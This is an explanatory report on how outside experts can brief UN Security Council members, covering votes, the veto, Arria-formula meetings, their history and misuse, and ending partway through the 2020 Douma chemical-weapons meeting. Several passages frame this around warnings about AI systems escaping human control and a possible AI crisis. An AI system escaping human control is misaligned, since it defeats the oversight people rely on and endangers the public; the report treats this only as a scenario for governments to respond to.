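# How outside experts reach the UN Security Council: Arria-formula meetings, formal briefings and warnings about AI

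## The Security Council and who may speak to it

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Diplomats from its fifteen member states do most of the talking. UN officials also speak to them often, and doctors, scientists, aid workers, campaigners and the heads of companies do so less often.

Outsiders can address Security Council members in two main ways. One is the Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that one or more members call to hear invited speakers. It does not count as a meeting of the Council. The Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria held the first in 1992. The other is an invitation to speak at a formal meeting, which has a number, an adopted agenda and an official record. Experts on artificial intelligence have been addressing Council members since 2023, and some have warned about AI systems that people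 can no longer control. Both routes depend on governments, so this section begins with how those governments organise their work on the Council.

### Members, presidency and agenda

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the permanent members. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. The United Nations' *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council* lists the elected members for 2026. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia serve until the end of that year, and Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia serve until the end of 2027. Because five seats change hands every January, a scientist who has found a willing ambassador this year may need a different one next year.

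Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Security Council Report is an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. According to its guide, *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), Council members used to apply "threat to the peace" mostly to conflicts between states, but have since extended it to pandemics, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Making such a finding is a political choice, and no fixed legal definition would stop members from treating an AI system that had escaped human control as a threat to the peace if enough of them wanted to.

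The Council presidency passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order. Latvia held it in November 2026 and Liberia in December. The president calls and chairs meetings, approves each meeting's draft agenda and plans the month's programme of work. Much of that programme is routine, because mandates expire and reports fall due on fixed dates, but presidents usually add a few events on subjects they care about. Liberia, one of the world's leading flag states for merchant ships, chose a debate on civilian seafarers caught in armed conflict. It also chose debates on drug trafficking and on what happens to a country after peacekeepers leave. Such events can bring a new subject to the Council, but each president has only a month to hold them.

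A president also needs the support of the other fourteen members. On 1 December 2026, members met to adopt Liberia's programme but disagreed over whether to hear from the head of the 1737 committee, which deals with sanctions on Iran. The Council therefore began the month on a provisional calendar, according to allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General* (2026). The same thing had happened in September 2018 over a meeting on Nicaragua and in February 2019 over one on Kosovo, though both meetings eventually went ahead.

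At the Council, "agenda" can mean the agenda of a single formal meeting, which members adopt as their first item of business, normally without a vote. It can also mean the standing list of all matters the Council has taken up at formal meetings and not finished with. An item drops off that list after three calendar years without a formal meeting on it, unless a state asks to keep it. Under the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current guide to its working methods, members can take up a deleted item again.

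### Votes and the veto

Under Article 27 of the Charter, which the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* reproduces, each member has one vote and every decision that comes to a vote needs nine in favour. No state can veto a decision on procedural matters, meaning how the Council conducts its work. On everything else, a single negative vote from a permanent member defeats the proposal. An abstention does not, so a permanent member that dislikes a text but can accept it may abstain and let it pass.

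In April 2026, vetoes stopped a draft resolution on the disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Recorded vetoes understate the effect of the veto power, because states often do not table a draft that they expect a permanent member to veto. In practice, states can also vote on matters in which they have a stake. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from some decisions about its peaceful settlement, but Security Council Report's handbook dates the last such abstention to 1960. If an AI crisis began at a company based in a permanent member, that state could veto the Council's response.

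Procedural votes matter more to outside speakers because they decide whom the Council hears. Members have come to accept that whether to hold a meeting, put an item on the agenda or invite someone to take part are procedural questions. A permanent member therefore cannot keep an expert out of a formal meeting by itself. A proposal needs nine votes from the fifteen members, so blocking it takes at least seven members voting no or abstaining.

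Security Council members usually settle procedural questions by consensus before a meeting, so only contested ones reach a vote. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) counts twelve proposals that went to a procedural vote between 2014 and February 2020. Six failed, and four of the six that passed got exactly the nine votes required. Some sponsors avoided the risk of losing by having nine or more members sign the letter asking for the meeting, which settled the result before the vote.

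### What can come out of a meeting

Many meetings produce only speeches. When members do agree on something afterwards, it usually takes one of three forms. The 2025 figures come from Colombia's representative, who gave them when presenting the Council's annual report, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Deeper Analysis of Inaction in Security Council Annual Report*.

| Outcome | What it needs | Standing | Number in 2025 |
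|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Formal decision, which can bind all UN member states | 44 |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | Formal decision, but without a vote | 8 |
| Press statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | Not a decision; expresses the members' shared view | 35 |

Whether a resolution is binding depends on its wording. States must comply with what the Council "decides", while "calls upon" introduces a recommendation. One member, known as the penholder, normally drafts the text on a given subject and leads the negotiation. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have held most of these roles since about 2010, although the 2024 note affirms that any member may be a penholder on any subject.

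The two kinds of statement carry less weight than a resolution but are in one respect harder to get, because any of the fifteen members can effectively block one by objecting. A resolution can pass despite the objections of several elected members. Presidential statements in particular have become scarce. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) puts the average for 2011 to 2020 at 22 a year, compared with six in 2023 and eight in 2025.

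Press statements are the lightest tool and can be the fastest. Members often issue them soon after a terrorist attack, for example, though negotiating one on a sensitive subject may take weeks. Members can also issue one on a matter that is not on the Council's agenda, so a press statement would suit a new kind of emergency.

### Who can put a matter before the Council

Any UN member state, even one that does not sit on the Security Council, may bring a dispute or a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter. Article 99 allows the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, to bring it "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. The General Assembly, which is also made up of states, can draw the Council's attention to a situation too.

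*Chapter I* of the UN Security Council's rules of procedure requires the president to call a meeting when any Council member requests one, or when a matter is referred under Article 35 or Article 99. The rule is applied more loosely in practice, though accounts differ on how loosely. Security Council Report writes that a president may choose not to call a requested meeting if members disagree about it. But *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure, states that presidents refuse a formal request only if every member agrees that the meeting should not take place.

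The commentary's version is closer to the text of the rule. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because once the president has opened the meeting, opponents can object to its agenda and force a procedural vote. So one state can usually make the others decide whether to meet, but if they resist, it still has to find nine votes. Opponents can also object to the timing. In a dispute discussed in the commentary, over a requested meeting on a language law, Belgium, France, Germany and Poland suggested that they objected less to the meeting than to its date. A few days' delay is a nuisance for most subjects but could be the whole problem in a fast-moving technical emergency.

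Persistent states can use these rules to get many meetings on a subject. *Latvia takes over UN Security Council presidency* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Council had held 16 official meetings on Ukraine in 2026 by early November, nearly all initiated by Latvia and its European allies. Russia, a party to that war and a permanent member, cannot use its veto to keep the subject off the agenda.

The Secretary-General's route does not depend on the interests of any one government, which makes it attractive for a danger that no government wants to take responsibility for. It is currently uncertain, however, because António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 and ten secret straw polls in the Council have not produced a successor. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions speculation among diplomats that one of the under-secretaries-general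 might act as caretaker. It is unclear whether a caretaker would feel entitled to use Article 99, on AI or anything else.

These rules do not mention private people or organisations. A scientist, a company or a charity has no right to call a meeting of the Council, put an item on the Council's agenda or speak at its meetings. Outsiders need a state or the UN Secretariat, the Secretary-General's staff, to arrange access for them. According to the United Nations, the Council invited 373 people to its meetings in 2025 under rule 39, which lets it hear from people it considers competent. That figure includes UN officials as well as outsiders.

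### Where members listen

Council members hear from other people in four settings:

- **Formal meeting:** members meet under an adopted agenda, usually in public, and may invite briefers, people who inform them at the start of the meeting.
- **Closed consultations:** the fifteen members talk among themselves in private, with no formal record, and may ask Secretariat officials to brief them.
- **Informal interactive dialogue:** members hold a closed, unrecorded conversation with invited guests, and the president normally takes the chair.
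- **Arria-formula meeting:** one or more members invite speakers they want the others to hear, without needing the agreement of the full Council, and the others may stay away.

In 2025 the Council held 255 formal meetings, 115 rounds of closed consultations and 8 informal interactive dialogues. Arria-formula meetings are not counted because they are not meetings of the Council, and Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) notes that they usually leave no record and no outcome. They take the fewest states to arrange but are also the furthest from a decision, which is a trade-off for anyone with a warning to deliver.

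Closed consultations are the hardest setting for an outsider to reach. Even staff of UN agencies are not normally admitted. However, any Council member may raise a concern there under the item "other matters", including one that an expert has shared with its diplomats. Under the 2024 note, members should give a day's notice when they can.

The Council can move quickly. Under the same note, members commit to being able to meet at any time and at short notice, and in 2025 they held 139 unscheduled meetings. So a crowded calendar is probably not the main obstacle for an expert who sees an AI crisis emerging. The expert would first have to persuade a government or a senior UN official to act, perhaps within days, on technical evidence that few diplomats could check themselves.

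## How an Arria-formula meeting is called and run

In March 1992 a Bosnian Croat priest, Jozo Zovko, came to New York with an eyewitness account of the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. He asked several Security Council members to see him, and only Diego Arria of Venezuela agreed, according to *The Arria Formula* (Paul, 2003), a history from the Global Policy Forum, which monitored the UN.

Arria was president of the Council that month but could not find a formal way for it to hear Zovko, because by long practice only national delegations, senior government officials and UN officials spoke at its meetings. He instead invited the other members to have coffee with the priest in the Delegates' Lounge at UN headquarters. In the PassBlue interview *How Arria-Formula Meetings Got Their Name*, he recalled being scandalised that the Secretariat had told members nothing of what Zovko described.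 He also said that secretaries-general disliked the format because they feared losing control over information. Arria is not a neutral witness, since he invented the format, but the meeting did give members a source that UN staff had not chosen for them.

Later meetings moved to a basement conference room with interpreters, but the basic procedure has not changed much. One Council member invites the others to come and listen to someone it wants them to hear.

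### The written rules

Neither the UN Charter nor the Council's rules of procedure mention Arria-formula meetings. Members rely on a few short texts instead.

The Secretariat wrote the oldest of these, a background note, in October 2002. It describes "very informal, confidential gatherings" that one or more members call on their own initiative, and says these gatherings "do not constitute an activity of the Council". The note recorded what members were already doing, and much of the practical detail below comes from it.

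In November 2006 the Council's working group on procedure reached a four-point "common understanding". The group encouraged members to plan Arria-formula meetings and take part in them, and to use the 2002 note as a guideline without making the format less flexible. It also encouraged convenors, the members that call the meetings, to organise them carefully so that they stay informal. The firmest point is that a convenor "should" tell the other members about the planned procedure and participants, preferably well in advance.

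The third text is the UN Security Council's guide to its working methods, which members call note 507 after its document number. The passage on Arria-formula meetings was paragraph 54 in the 2006 version, 65 in 2010 and 98 in 2017, and is now paragraph 109 in the 2024 version. The United Nations' *Implementation of the note by the President of the Security Council* (2026), the transcript of a debate in August 2026, shows that the 2024 version was still in force then. In paragraph 109, members say they intend to use the meetings as "a flexible and informal forum for enhancing their deliberations", to which they may invite "any Member State, relevant organization or individual". They also agree to consider using the meetings for more contact with non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and they encourage "lengthening lead times" and "defining topics that participants might address".

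The wording has changed little since 2006. The main change is that the 2024 version no longer encourages members to let speakers take part by video. The omission is unlikely to be a ban, since members held many Arria-formula meetings online during the pandemic and a different paragraph of the 2024 note supports video briefings to the Council. Under paragraph 110, members will also consider making better use of the format to hear from states outside the Council.

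In *What determines whether or not an Arria-formula meeting will be webcast?* (2023), Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a reference book on Council procedure, read the 2002 note as setting only two real requirements. A Council member has to convene the meeting, and the subject has to fall within the Council's responsibilities. The second requirement is easy to meet, given that members have held Arria-formula meetings on food security and on poaching. The working group has tried to agree on new guidelines since 2006, without success.

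### What informal status means

Members that object to an Arria-formula meeting cannot stop it, but they can show disapproval by staying away, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* points out, or by leaving early. On 5 April 2023, the representatives of the United States, the United Kingdom, Albania and Malta walked out of a meeting Russia had called when its children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, spoke, CNN (2023) reported.

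A diplomat who misses an Arria-formula meeting cannot look up what the expert said, because there is no official record as there is for a formal meeting. The subject is also not added to the Council's standing agenda. If a speaker convinces members that action is needed, they have to negotiate it elsewhere.

### Finding a convenor and co-hosts

An outsider first needs one of the Security Council's fifteen members to convene the meeting. That government decides alone, normally through its mission, the office that represents it at the UN. Arria told PassBlue that Venezuela could call a meeting with the same influence as Russia, the United States or China. He is right about the power to call one, because the requirements are the same for every member.

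Elected members are often well suited to host a meeting on an unfamiliar subject. They have used Arria-formula meetings to promote their priorities and to test issues they wanted to bring into the Council, according to Security Council Report (2023). A permanent member offers continuity because it will still have a seat when the elected members have left, but its rivals may be suspicious of the meeting from the start.

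The Council president can also convene an Arria-formula meeting, as Arria did, but does so for his or her own country and not for the Council. The 2002 note records a preference for leaving such initiatives to other members. So an expert seeking an Arria-formula meeting loses little by missing the chance to interest this month's president.

The convenor may then look for co-hosts, and again no rule limits the choice. Since 2017 these have sometimes included states outside the Council. In June 2023 Malta co-hosted a meeting on counter-terrorism with two other Council members, Mozambique and the United States, and with Costa Rica, Jordan, Mexico, New Zealand and Spain from outside the Council. States outside the Council cannot convene a meeting by themselves, however. In the 1990s the president of the General Assembly, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, wanted to give all UN members that right, but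 Arria objected that the format had to stay manageable.

Co-hosts show that more than one government shares a concern, and one co-host from another region or political camp probably helps more than several from the same one. A state with direct experience of the problem can also make the meeting more credible. The Central African Republic, for example, co-hosted a 2019 meeting on children in armed conflict that dealt with its own situation. Adding co-hosts is likely to take time, since each government may want a say on the title, the speakers and the date. In an emergency a single convenor is enough.

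Sievers and Daws argue in *After several years of drift* (2019) that open Arria-formula meetings with outside co-hosts have become, in all but name, "side events", the panels and talks that any UN member can hold at headquarters. The comparison is a little harsh, because a Council member still invites all the others to an Arria-formula meeting. But it is a fair warning that the label does not guarantee serious attention.

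### The concept note and the speakers

The convenor sets out the subject, questions and speakers in a short concept note. The common understanding only requires the convenor to inform the other members, who do not have to approve the note. Note 507 encourages the convenor to define the topics that speakers might address.

For example, *Freshwater Resources and Related Infrastructure under Attack* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of Viet Nam to the United Nations, reproduces the concept note for a meeting on attacks on water supplies in armed conflict. The note begins with the time and place: Friday 23 May 2025, 3 to 6 p.m., in Conference Room 1. It then names four briefers: the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the head of the World Health Organization, a deputy head of the UN children's agency and a regional manager from Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation.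 An introduction to the problem follows.

The note has modest status, but it matters for a technical subject because diplomats use such papers to prepare their statements and, if necessary, to ask their capitals for instructions. A broad title makes it easier for everyone to attend and say something general. A narrow question, such as whether governments should be told when a certain kind of accident happens, is more likely to produce an answer, but it gives opponents more to object to.

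The convenor also chooses the speakers. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2023), the convenor has complete discretion, and other members cannot block a speaker. On 17 March 2023, Russia asked the Council to hear Daria Morozova, the human rights commissioner of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic, at a formal meeting. The United States called for a procedural vote, and the request failed, with four members in favour, eight against and three abstaining. Russia then invited her to its Arria-formula meeting on 5 April, and no member could put that invitation to a vote.

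Convenors did not always have this freedom in practice. When Chile tried to arrange a meeting with humanitarian NGOs in 1996, the United Kingdom, Russia and others insisted that the format was for officials. Chile had to invent a separate format, which members used once. The following year Portugal wanted to invite Pierre Sané, the head of Amnesty International. Under pressure from permanent members, it held the meeting as an "ad hoc" event, because some delegations would not let it count as an Arria-formula meeting. Paul dates the next briefing by NGOs to April 2000, after British policy had changed.

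NGOs now regularly take part in Arria-formula meetings. Security Council Report counted 22 meetings in 2019, 17 of which had speakers from civil society. Still, the episode shows that the convenor's discretion depends on custom, and that a small state may give way to a large one even when no rule requires it to.

A famous speaker attracts senior diplomats and journalists, but someone with first-hand knowledge, such as Zovko, may have more to tell them. Convenors often invite both, as they did for the panel on water, though each extra speaker leaves less time for questions.

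### Invitations and notice

The convenor's mission, not the Secretariat, sends the other fourteen Council members a written invitation giving the place, date, time and name of the speaker. The meeting does not normally appear in the *Journal of the United Nations*, the daily list of meetings, or in the Council's monthly programme of work. The 2024 note provides for an unofficial list of activities outside the programme, but the Council's president decides what to put on it. Outsiders therefore tend to learn of a meeting from the missions involved or from organisations that follow the Council.

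None of the texts sets a minimum period of notice. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Arria-formula Meetings* gives dates for three recent concept notes:

| Subject | Convenor | Date of concept note | Date of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats | Republic of Korea | 3 April 2024 | 4 April 2024 |
| Clearing landmines | Japan | 11 December 2024 | 12 December 2024 |
| Peacebuilding | Somalia | 8 January 2026 | 12 January 2026 |

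These gaps of one to four days probably understate the real notice. The convenors may have sent the notes or the invitations to members before the listed dates, and they would have needed time to arrange speakers. Convenors can also postpone a meeting, as Russia did when it moved one on sanctions and counter-terrorism from 20 February 2024 to 25 March.

The most quickly arranged Arria-formula meeting on record took place on 19 March 2018. Council members had gathered for a formal meeting, requested by France with the support of six other members, to hear Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, on the situation in Syria. Russia objected, and the proposal to go ahead got eight votes, one too few. Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia voted against it, while Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea and Ethiopia abstained, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2018).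 France and its partners immediately called an Arria-formula meeting, and Zeid gave his briefing later that afternoon in a UN conference room. All fifteen members attended, including the four that had voted against the formal meeting, according to Amnesty International's account, *New low for the UN Security Council* (Tadros, 2018).

So an Arria-formula meeting can be arranged within hours. But the circumstances here were unusually favorable. The speaker was in the building with his briefing ready, the diplomats had already set aside the afternoon, and seven governments had agreed beforehand that they wanted to hear him. An expert starting with a phone call to a mission would have none of these advantages.

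### The room and the interpreters

Under the 2002 note, Arria-formula meetings are held in a conference room, not in the room the Council uses for closed consultations. The Secretariat provides interpreters and a conference officer. Other UN officials are not expected to attend unless the convenor invites them, so an expert who wants the relevant UN department to hear the warning should ask the convenor early to invite it.

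Convenors have used rooms of very different sizes, up to the Trusteeship Council chamber. A larger room has space for other states, journalists and NGOs, but makes it harder to interrupt a speaker and ask what a technical term means.

The convenor can hold the meeting outside UN premises. Norway held one on Afghanistan in its own mission in October 2022. Members have met local NGOs in Kabul and Nairobi while travelling, and during the pandemic they met online. Estonia called an online meeting in May 2020 to mark 75 years since the end of the Second World War in Europe. It drew 76 states, 45 of them represented by a foreign minister or someone more senior. For an urgent briefing, the convenor could use a mission's meeting room or a video call instead of waiting for a free UN room, but might have to do without UN interpreters.

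### Open, closed or webcast

For about twenty years nearly all Arria-formula meetings were closed, with only Council members and invited guests in the room. That began to change in 2012, when Portugal and the United Kingdom officially let other missions attend a meeting on women's role in mediation. The first Arria-formula meeting the UN webcast, on 8 August 2016, was about the siege of Aleppo in Syria. In 2018 the UN webcast 16 of the 21 meetings.

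The convenor decides whether the meeting is open. The obvious reason to open it is publicity. In Arria's view, an open meeting also prevents permanent members from claiming later that they did not know about what was discussed. This helps anyone whose warning governments might prefer to forget.

The reason for closing Arria-formula meetings is that people speak more freely in private. Sievers and Daws argue that open meetings have probably given Council members less detailed and less sensitive information. Speakers from conflict zones may put themselves or their families at risk by speaking publicly, and diplomats read out prepared statements instead of asking questions. Governments also find it harder to compromise in public. Much of this would apply to an engineer with confidential knowledge of a company's AI systems, who might be able to describe a fault to fifteen diplomats in private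 but not in a public meeting.

Some Arria-formula meetings are still closed. Kenya held a closed meeting on hate speech in late 2021, and Security Council Report lists one that Switzerland organised in December 2023 on women's perspectives on Afghanistan. A convenor can also hold a public meeting for the general warning and a private conversation for the details.

Webcasting is the only step that other Council members can block. According to Security Council Report, a broadcast on UN TV requires the consent of all fifteen members. China objected to the webcast of a meeting on human rights in North Korea on 17 March 2023. Less than three weeks later, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the webcast of Russia's meeting on Ukrainian children. Russia's deputy ambassador then announced that Russia would block the webcasts of "all similar meetings", and in June it reportedly objected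 to the webcast of Malta's meeting on counter-terrorism.

Sievers and Daws dispute that any such right exists. They argue that if the meeting is not a Council activity, no member can use its Council seat to limit what another does in its national capacity. A convenor that gives up the webcast does so voluntarily, perhaps to keep the quarrel from overshadowing the briefing or because it hopes to block someone else's webcast one day. Their reading fits the 2002 note better than the supposed rule of consent does. But convenors keep giving way, and with little time before a meeting, it is hard to tell a custom that everybody follows from a rule.

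The objection has little effect in any case. Albania showed the North Korea meeting live on its mission's Facebook page, Russia did the same with its own, and Malta promised to share a recording. But footage is harder for the public to find when it isn't on the UN's website, so an expert who wants the warning to remain easy to find should ask the convenor in advance who will record the meeting and where the recording will be posted.

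### Chairing the meeting and writing it up

The convenor chairs the meeting, represented by its ambassador or a more senior visitor. For example, an assistant minister from the United Arab Emirates was due to chair the December 2023 meeting on AI and disinformation that his country called with Albania. The chair can decide the order of speakers and how long they get, since there are no rules on either in the texts. Most meetings now consist of briefings followed by prepared statements, so a chair who wants a conversation has to plan for it, for example by taking questions straight after each briefing.

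After the meeting, the convenor may send the Council president a letter with a summary and ask for it to be issued as a Council document. Sievers and Daws (2016) explain in *Summaries of "Arria-formula" meetings published as Security Council documents* that the other members do not have to agree to the summary because it appears under the convenor's name. Some members dislike the practice because it leaves an official trace of an unofficial meeting. Convenors have usually responded by adding a disclaimer that the text is their own reading of the discussion and does not commit anyone else.

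Summaries have been rare. The United Kingdom had the first one issued in 2007, fifteen years after Zovko's visit, and by mid-2016 there had been only five. Convenors have more often had their concept notes circulated in the same way. This takes less work, but a concept note describes only what the meeting was meant to discuss.

A summary can also take weeks to appear. Angola and Spain sent their summary of a 2016 meeting on food security 51 days after it took place. The UN Digital Library dates the summary of a 4 June 2025 meeting on the war in Ukraine to 14 July, 40 days later. No rule requires these delays, and a convenor could send a page of main points the next morning.

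Publishing a summary of the meeting can help a convenor who wants the Council to take up a subject formally. Australia, France and the United States held an Arria-formula meeting in April 2014 on a UN inquiry into human rights in North Korea. In July they had a summary issued as a Council document, with a letter arguing that the Council should discuss the inquiry's findings formally and consider acting on them. That December ten members asked the Council to put the situation in North Korea on its agenda. The summary was probably a small part of the reason, but with the letter it had already put the findings and the request for a formal discussion among the Council's papers.

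## What Arria-formula meetings have been used for, and how they fail

Security Council members held 320 Arria-formula meetings between March 1992 and April 2021, according to Security Council Report. Of these, 207 were about a country or region and 113 about a broader theme. Africa was the subject of 114, more than all other regions together. The pace has varied a lot:

| Period | Meetings |
|---|---|
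| 1990s | About 8 a year, with a peak of 20 in 1996 |
| 2003 to 2011 | Just over 5 a year |
| 2018 | 21 |
| 2019 | 22 |
| 2020 | 22 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025, up to 5 August | 11 |

Other counts differ slightly. For example, PassBlue's *Does the UN Security Council Have an Arria-Formula Problem?* gives 24 for 2020.

### From one war to almost any subject

The early meetings were mostly about the wars in the former Yugoslavia, including six of the seven held in 1993. But few of the guests were eyewitnesses like Zovko. In Security Council Report's table of meetings, most speakers in the 1990s are presidents, foreign ministers and envoys, such as Yasser Arafat, who spoke about East Jerusalem in March 1997.

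Meetings on broad themes became more common after 2000, when NGOs gained regular access. Members heard about children in war, women in peace negotiations, small arms and Africa's food crisis. Some convenors also invited celebrities. In September 2006, for example, the United States brought the actor George Clooney and the Nobel laureate Elie Wiesel to talk about Darfur.

Later convenors used the format to discuss new kinds of threats. Spain and Senegal held the first Arria-formula meeting on cybersecurity in November 2016. In January 2025 the United States held one on commercial spyware, with speakers from Google and from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. This is encouraging for anyone with a technical warning, because these meetings can cover subjects the Council has never discussed before.

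Elected members have convened most of the meetings. France, the United Kingdom and the United States became more active in the 2000s, while China and Russia hardly used the format until 2020. Russia had called only four meetings before then, the last in 1998, but it called nine between January 2020 and April 2021. It convened four of the 15 meetings in 2024 and four of the first 11 in 2025. All four in 2025 were about Ukraine.

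### Why members used it more

Diego Arria told PassBlue that the Council was deadlocked, "hostage" to China, Russia and the United States, and that Arria-formula meetings were the only way left to raise many issues. The record partly supports him. Security Council Report counted at least six meetings in 2019 on subjects that might divide members, such as Syria, Myanmar and climate change, and at least ten in 2020.

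Deadlock explains only some of these meetings. Many that elected members called in those years were on subjects with general support, such as the Afghan peace process, and their speakers could probably have addressed a formal meeting. Formal meetings were also becoming more open. Nine women from civil society briefed the Council in 2016, and 40 did in 2019.

Publicity better explains why members hold these meetings. Members became keener on the format once UN TV began broadcasting the meetings in 2016. The pandemic then made them easier to organise, since guests could speak from home. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, said in 2021 that some of his online speakers would never have made it to a meeting in person. Russia also complained that some of its speakers had trouble getting US visas.

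Other diplomats think heavy use has made the format less valuable. Christoph Heusgen, a former German ambassador, told PassBlue that Russia was using it to spread misinformation, especially about Ukraine. India has objected for longer. In 2003 Pakistan, then a Council member, tried to hold a meeting with Kashmiri dissidents. Between then and May 2021, India took part in only two Arria-formula meetings. Some governments now see the meetings as a way to influence public opinion rather than a serious source of information for the Council.

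Members held fewer Arria-formula meetings in 2024 than in 1996, yet the complaints come from recent years. The way convenors use the meetings has probably done more damage than the number they hold.

### How the meetings fail

Russia used the title of its meeting on 25 October 2024 to accuse Ukraine's forces of systematically breaking the laws of war on Russian soil. Security Council Report lists two speakers. Rodion Miroshnik was the Russian Foreign Ministry's ambassador-at-large on "the Crimes of the Kyiv Regime". Maxim Grigoriev belonged to Russia's Civic Chamber, a state advisory body, and chaired a "public tribunal" on Ukraine that the Chamber had set up. Both men had spoken at a Russian meeting that August, and Grigoriev was a listed speaker at two more in 2025.

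Russia called another meeting for 17 July 2026. Its title translates as "The Power of Terror: Crimes of the Kyiv Regime in Ukraine and Beyond", according to *Россия 17 июля проведет неформальное заседание СБ ООН* (2026), a notice from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. A title like this states a conclusion before the meeting begins, so diplomats who disagree have little reason to come with questions.

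The United States has done this too. In May 2024 it held a meeting with a single speaker, called "Condemning Hostage-Taking in Israel on October 7 as a Psychological Tool of Terrorism". Many governments would agree with that title and reject the Russian ones, but neither country was asking the other members an open question.

Invited speakers can also find that the meeting is not what they expected. Lawrence Wilkerson was chief of staff to Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, when Powell made false claims about Iraqi weapons to the Council in 2003. Russia invited Wilkerson to a meeting in April 2021, and he expected a serious discussion of how international organisations stay independent. He told PassBlue that the participants "just wanted to throw rocks at one another". He called the Russian propaganda "terrible" but mostly blamed the process, which he said every member tolerated and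 used.

Sometimes the two sides of a dispute hold separate meetings. On 13 January 2025 the United Kingdom convened one on Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners. The speakers were a member of a UN commission of inquiry, a former prisoner of war and two Ukrainian activists. Eleven days later Russia convened one on alleged Ukrainian atrocities, where the speakers were a German journalist, two residents of the town of Selydove and Grigoriev. Both countries found speakers who could describe what they had seen, as Zovko did, but holding separate meetings made it harder to compare their accounts.

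States can also use a meeting on a broad theme to pursue a specific dispute. In June 2026 China and Pakistan held a meeting on the gap between the Council's decisions and what states do about them. Radio Pakistan's *China and Pakistan co-organise Arria-Formula meeting of UNSC* (2026) reported that Pakistan's ambassador used it to accuse others of ignoring the Council's resolutions on Kashmir. Radio Pakistan is a state broadcaster and gave only Pakistan's side. India was not a Council member that year. The general question is fair, but the meeting also let Pakistan raise the dispute that had turned India against the format in 2003.

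Members who resent a meeting may send someone junior. At a meeting on chemical weapons between 2022 and 2024, the United Kingdom's speaker was Phipps, its deputy political coordinator. He called the event a "charade" and admitted that he would say nothing unexpected (*We must continue strengthening implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A junior diplomat can still report back to the capital, but is less likely to change a government's position.

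Others stay away or walk out, as four members did in April 2023. Non-Western states also boycott meetings, including ones held outside the Arria formula. In May 2020, Russia and China skipped a meeting between Council members and chemical weapons officials (Masterson, 2020, *Russia, China Skip Syrian Chemical Weapons Meeting*).

In 2021 Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, told PassBlue that if Western members blocked webcasts of Russia's meetings, Russia would block webcasts of theirs. In 2023 each side blocked the other's webcasts.

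Many meetings also have no follow-up. Russia wrote its own summary of its June 2025 meeting on the "ideological roots" of the war in Ukraine and had it issued as a Council document, but other members could easily ignore it.

### Ian Henderson and the Douma report

Technical experts can learn the most from a meeting on 20 January 2020, when Russia presented a former weapons inspector who disputed his own organisation's findings.

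On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, during a Syrian government offensive. About a week after reports of a chemical attack there, the United States, France and the United Kingdom bombed Syrian military sites. Russia, Syria's ally, denied that anyone had used chemical weapons and said Western intelligence services had staged the incident.

In March 2019 a fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty banning these weapons, reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who, but it identified two yellow gas cylinders as the possible source. If the cylinders had fallen from an aircraft, the Syrian government was responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft.

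Ian Henderson, an engineer who had inspected the cylinders, concluded in an internal assessment that someone had more likely placed them by hand. A group of activists and academics put the assessment online in May 2019, and the OPCW suspended him two days later.

Russia's interest went beyond Douma. In 2017 it had vetoed the renewal of a UN–OPCW body that named the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's member states then voted, over Russian opposition, to create a new team to do this. The new team was about to publish its first findings. al-bab's *Russia steps up its campaign to discredit OPCW investigations* (2020), a critical account on a website about the Arab world, described the attack on the Douma report as partly a "pre-emptive strike" against the new team.

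Russia told the other members on 6 January that it would hold an Arria-formula meeting about Douma. It had still not announced the speakers by the day of the meeting, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Syria Chemical Weapons* (2020). The speakers were Grigoriev and Henderson, along with the Syrian ambassador to the UN and Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin. A Chinese diplomat had invited Henderson, who spoke by video because of a problem with his US travel clearance.

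In *Statement by Ian Henderson* (2020), which lasted a few minutes, Henderson said that by July 2018 the inspectors who had been to Douma seriously doubted that a chemical attack had happened. He said that managers then gave the work to a "core team" that left out those inspectors, and that the final report reversed the inspectors' view without explaining what new evidence had prompted the change. He also said that his own six months of engineering work further supported the view that there had been no attack.

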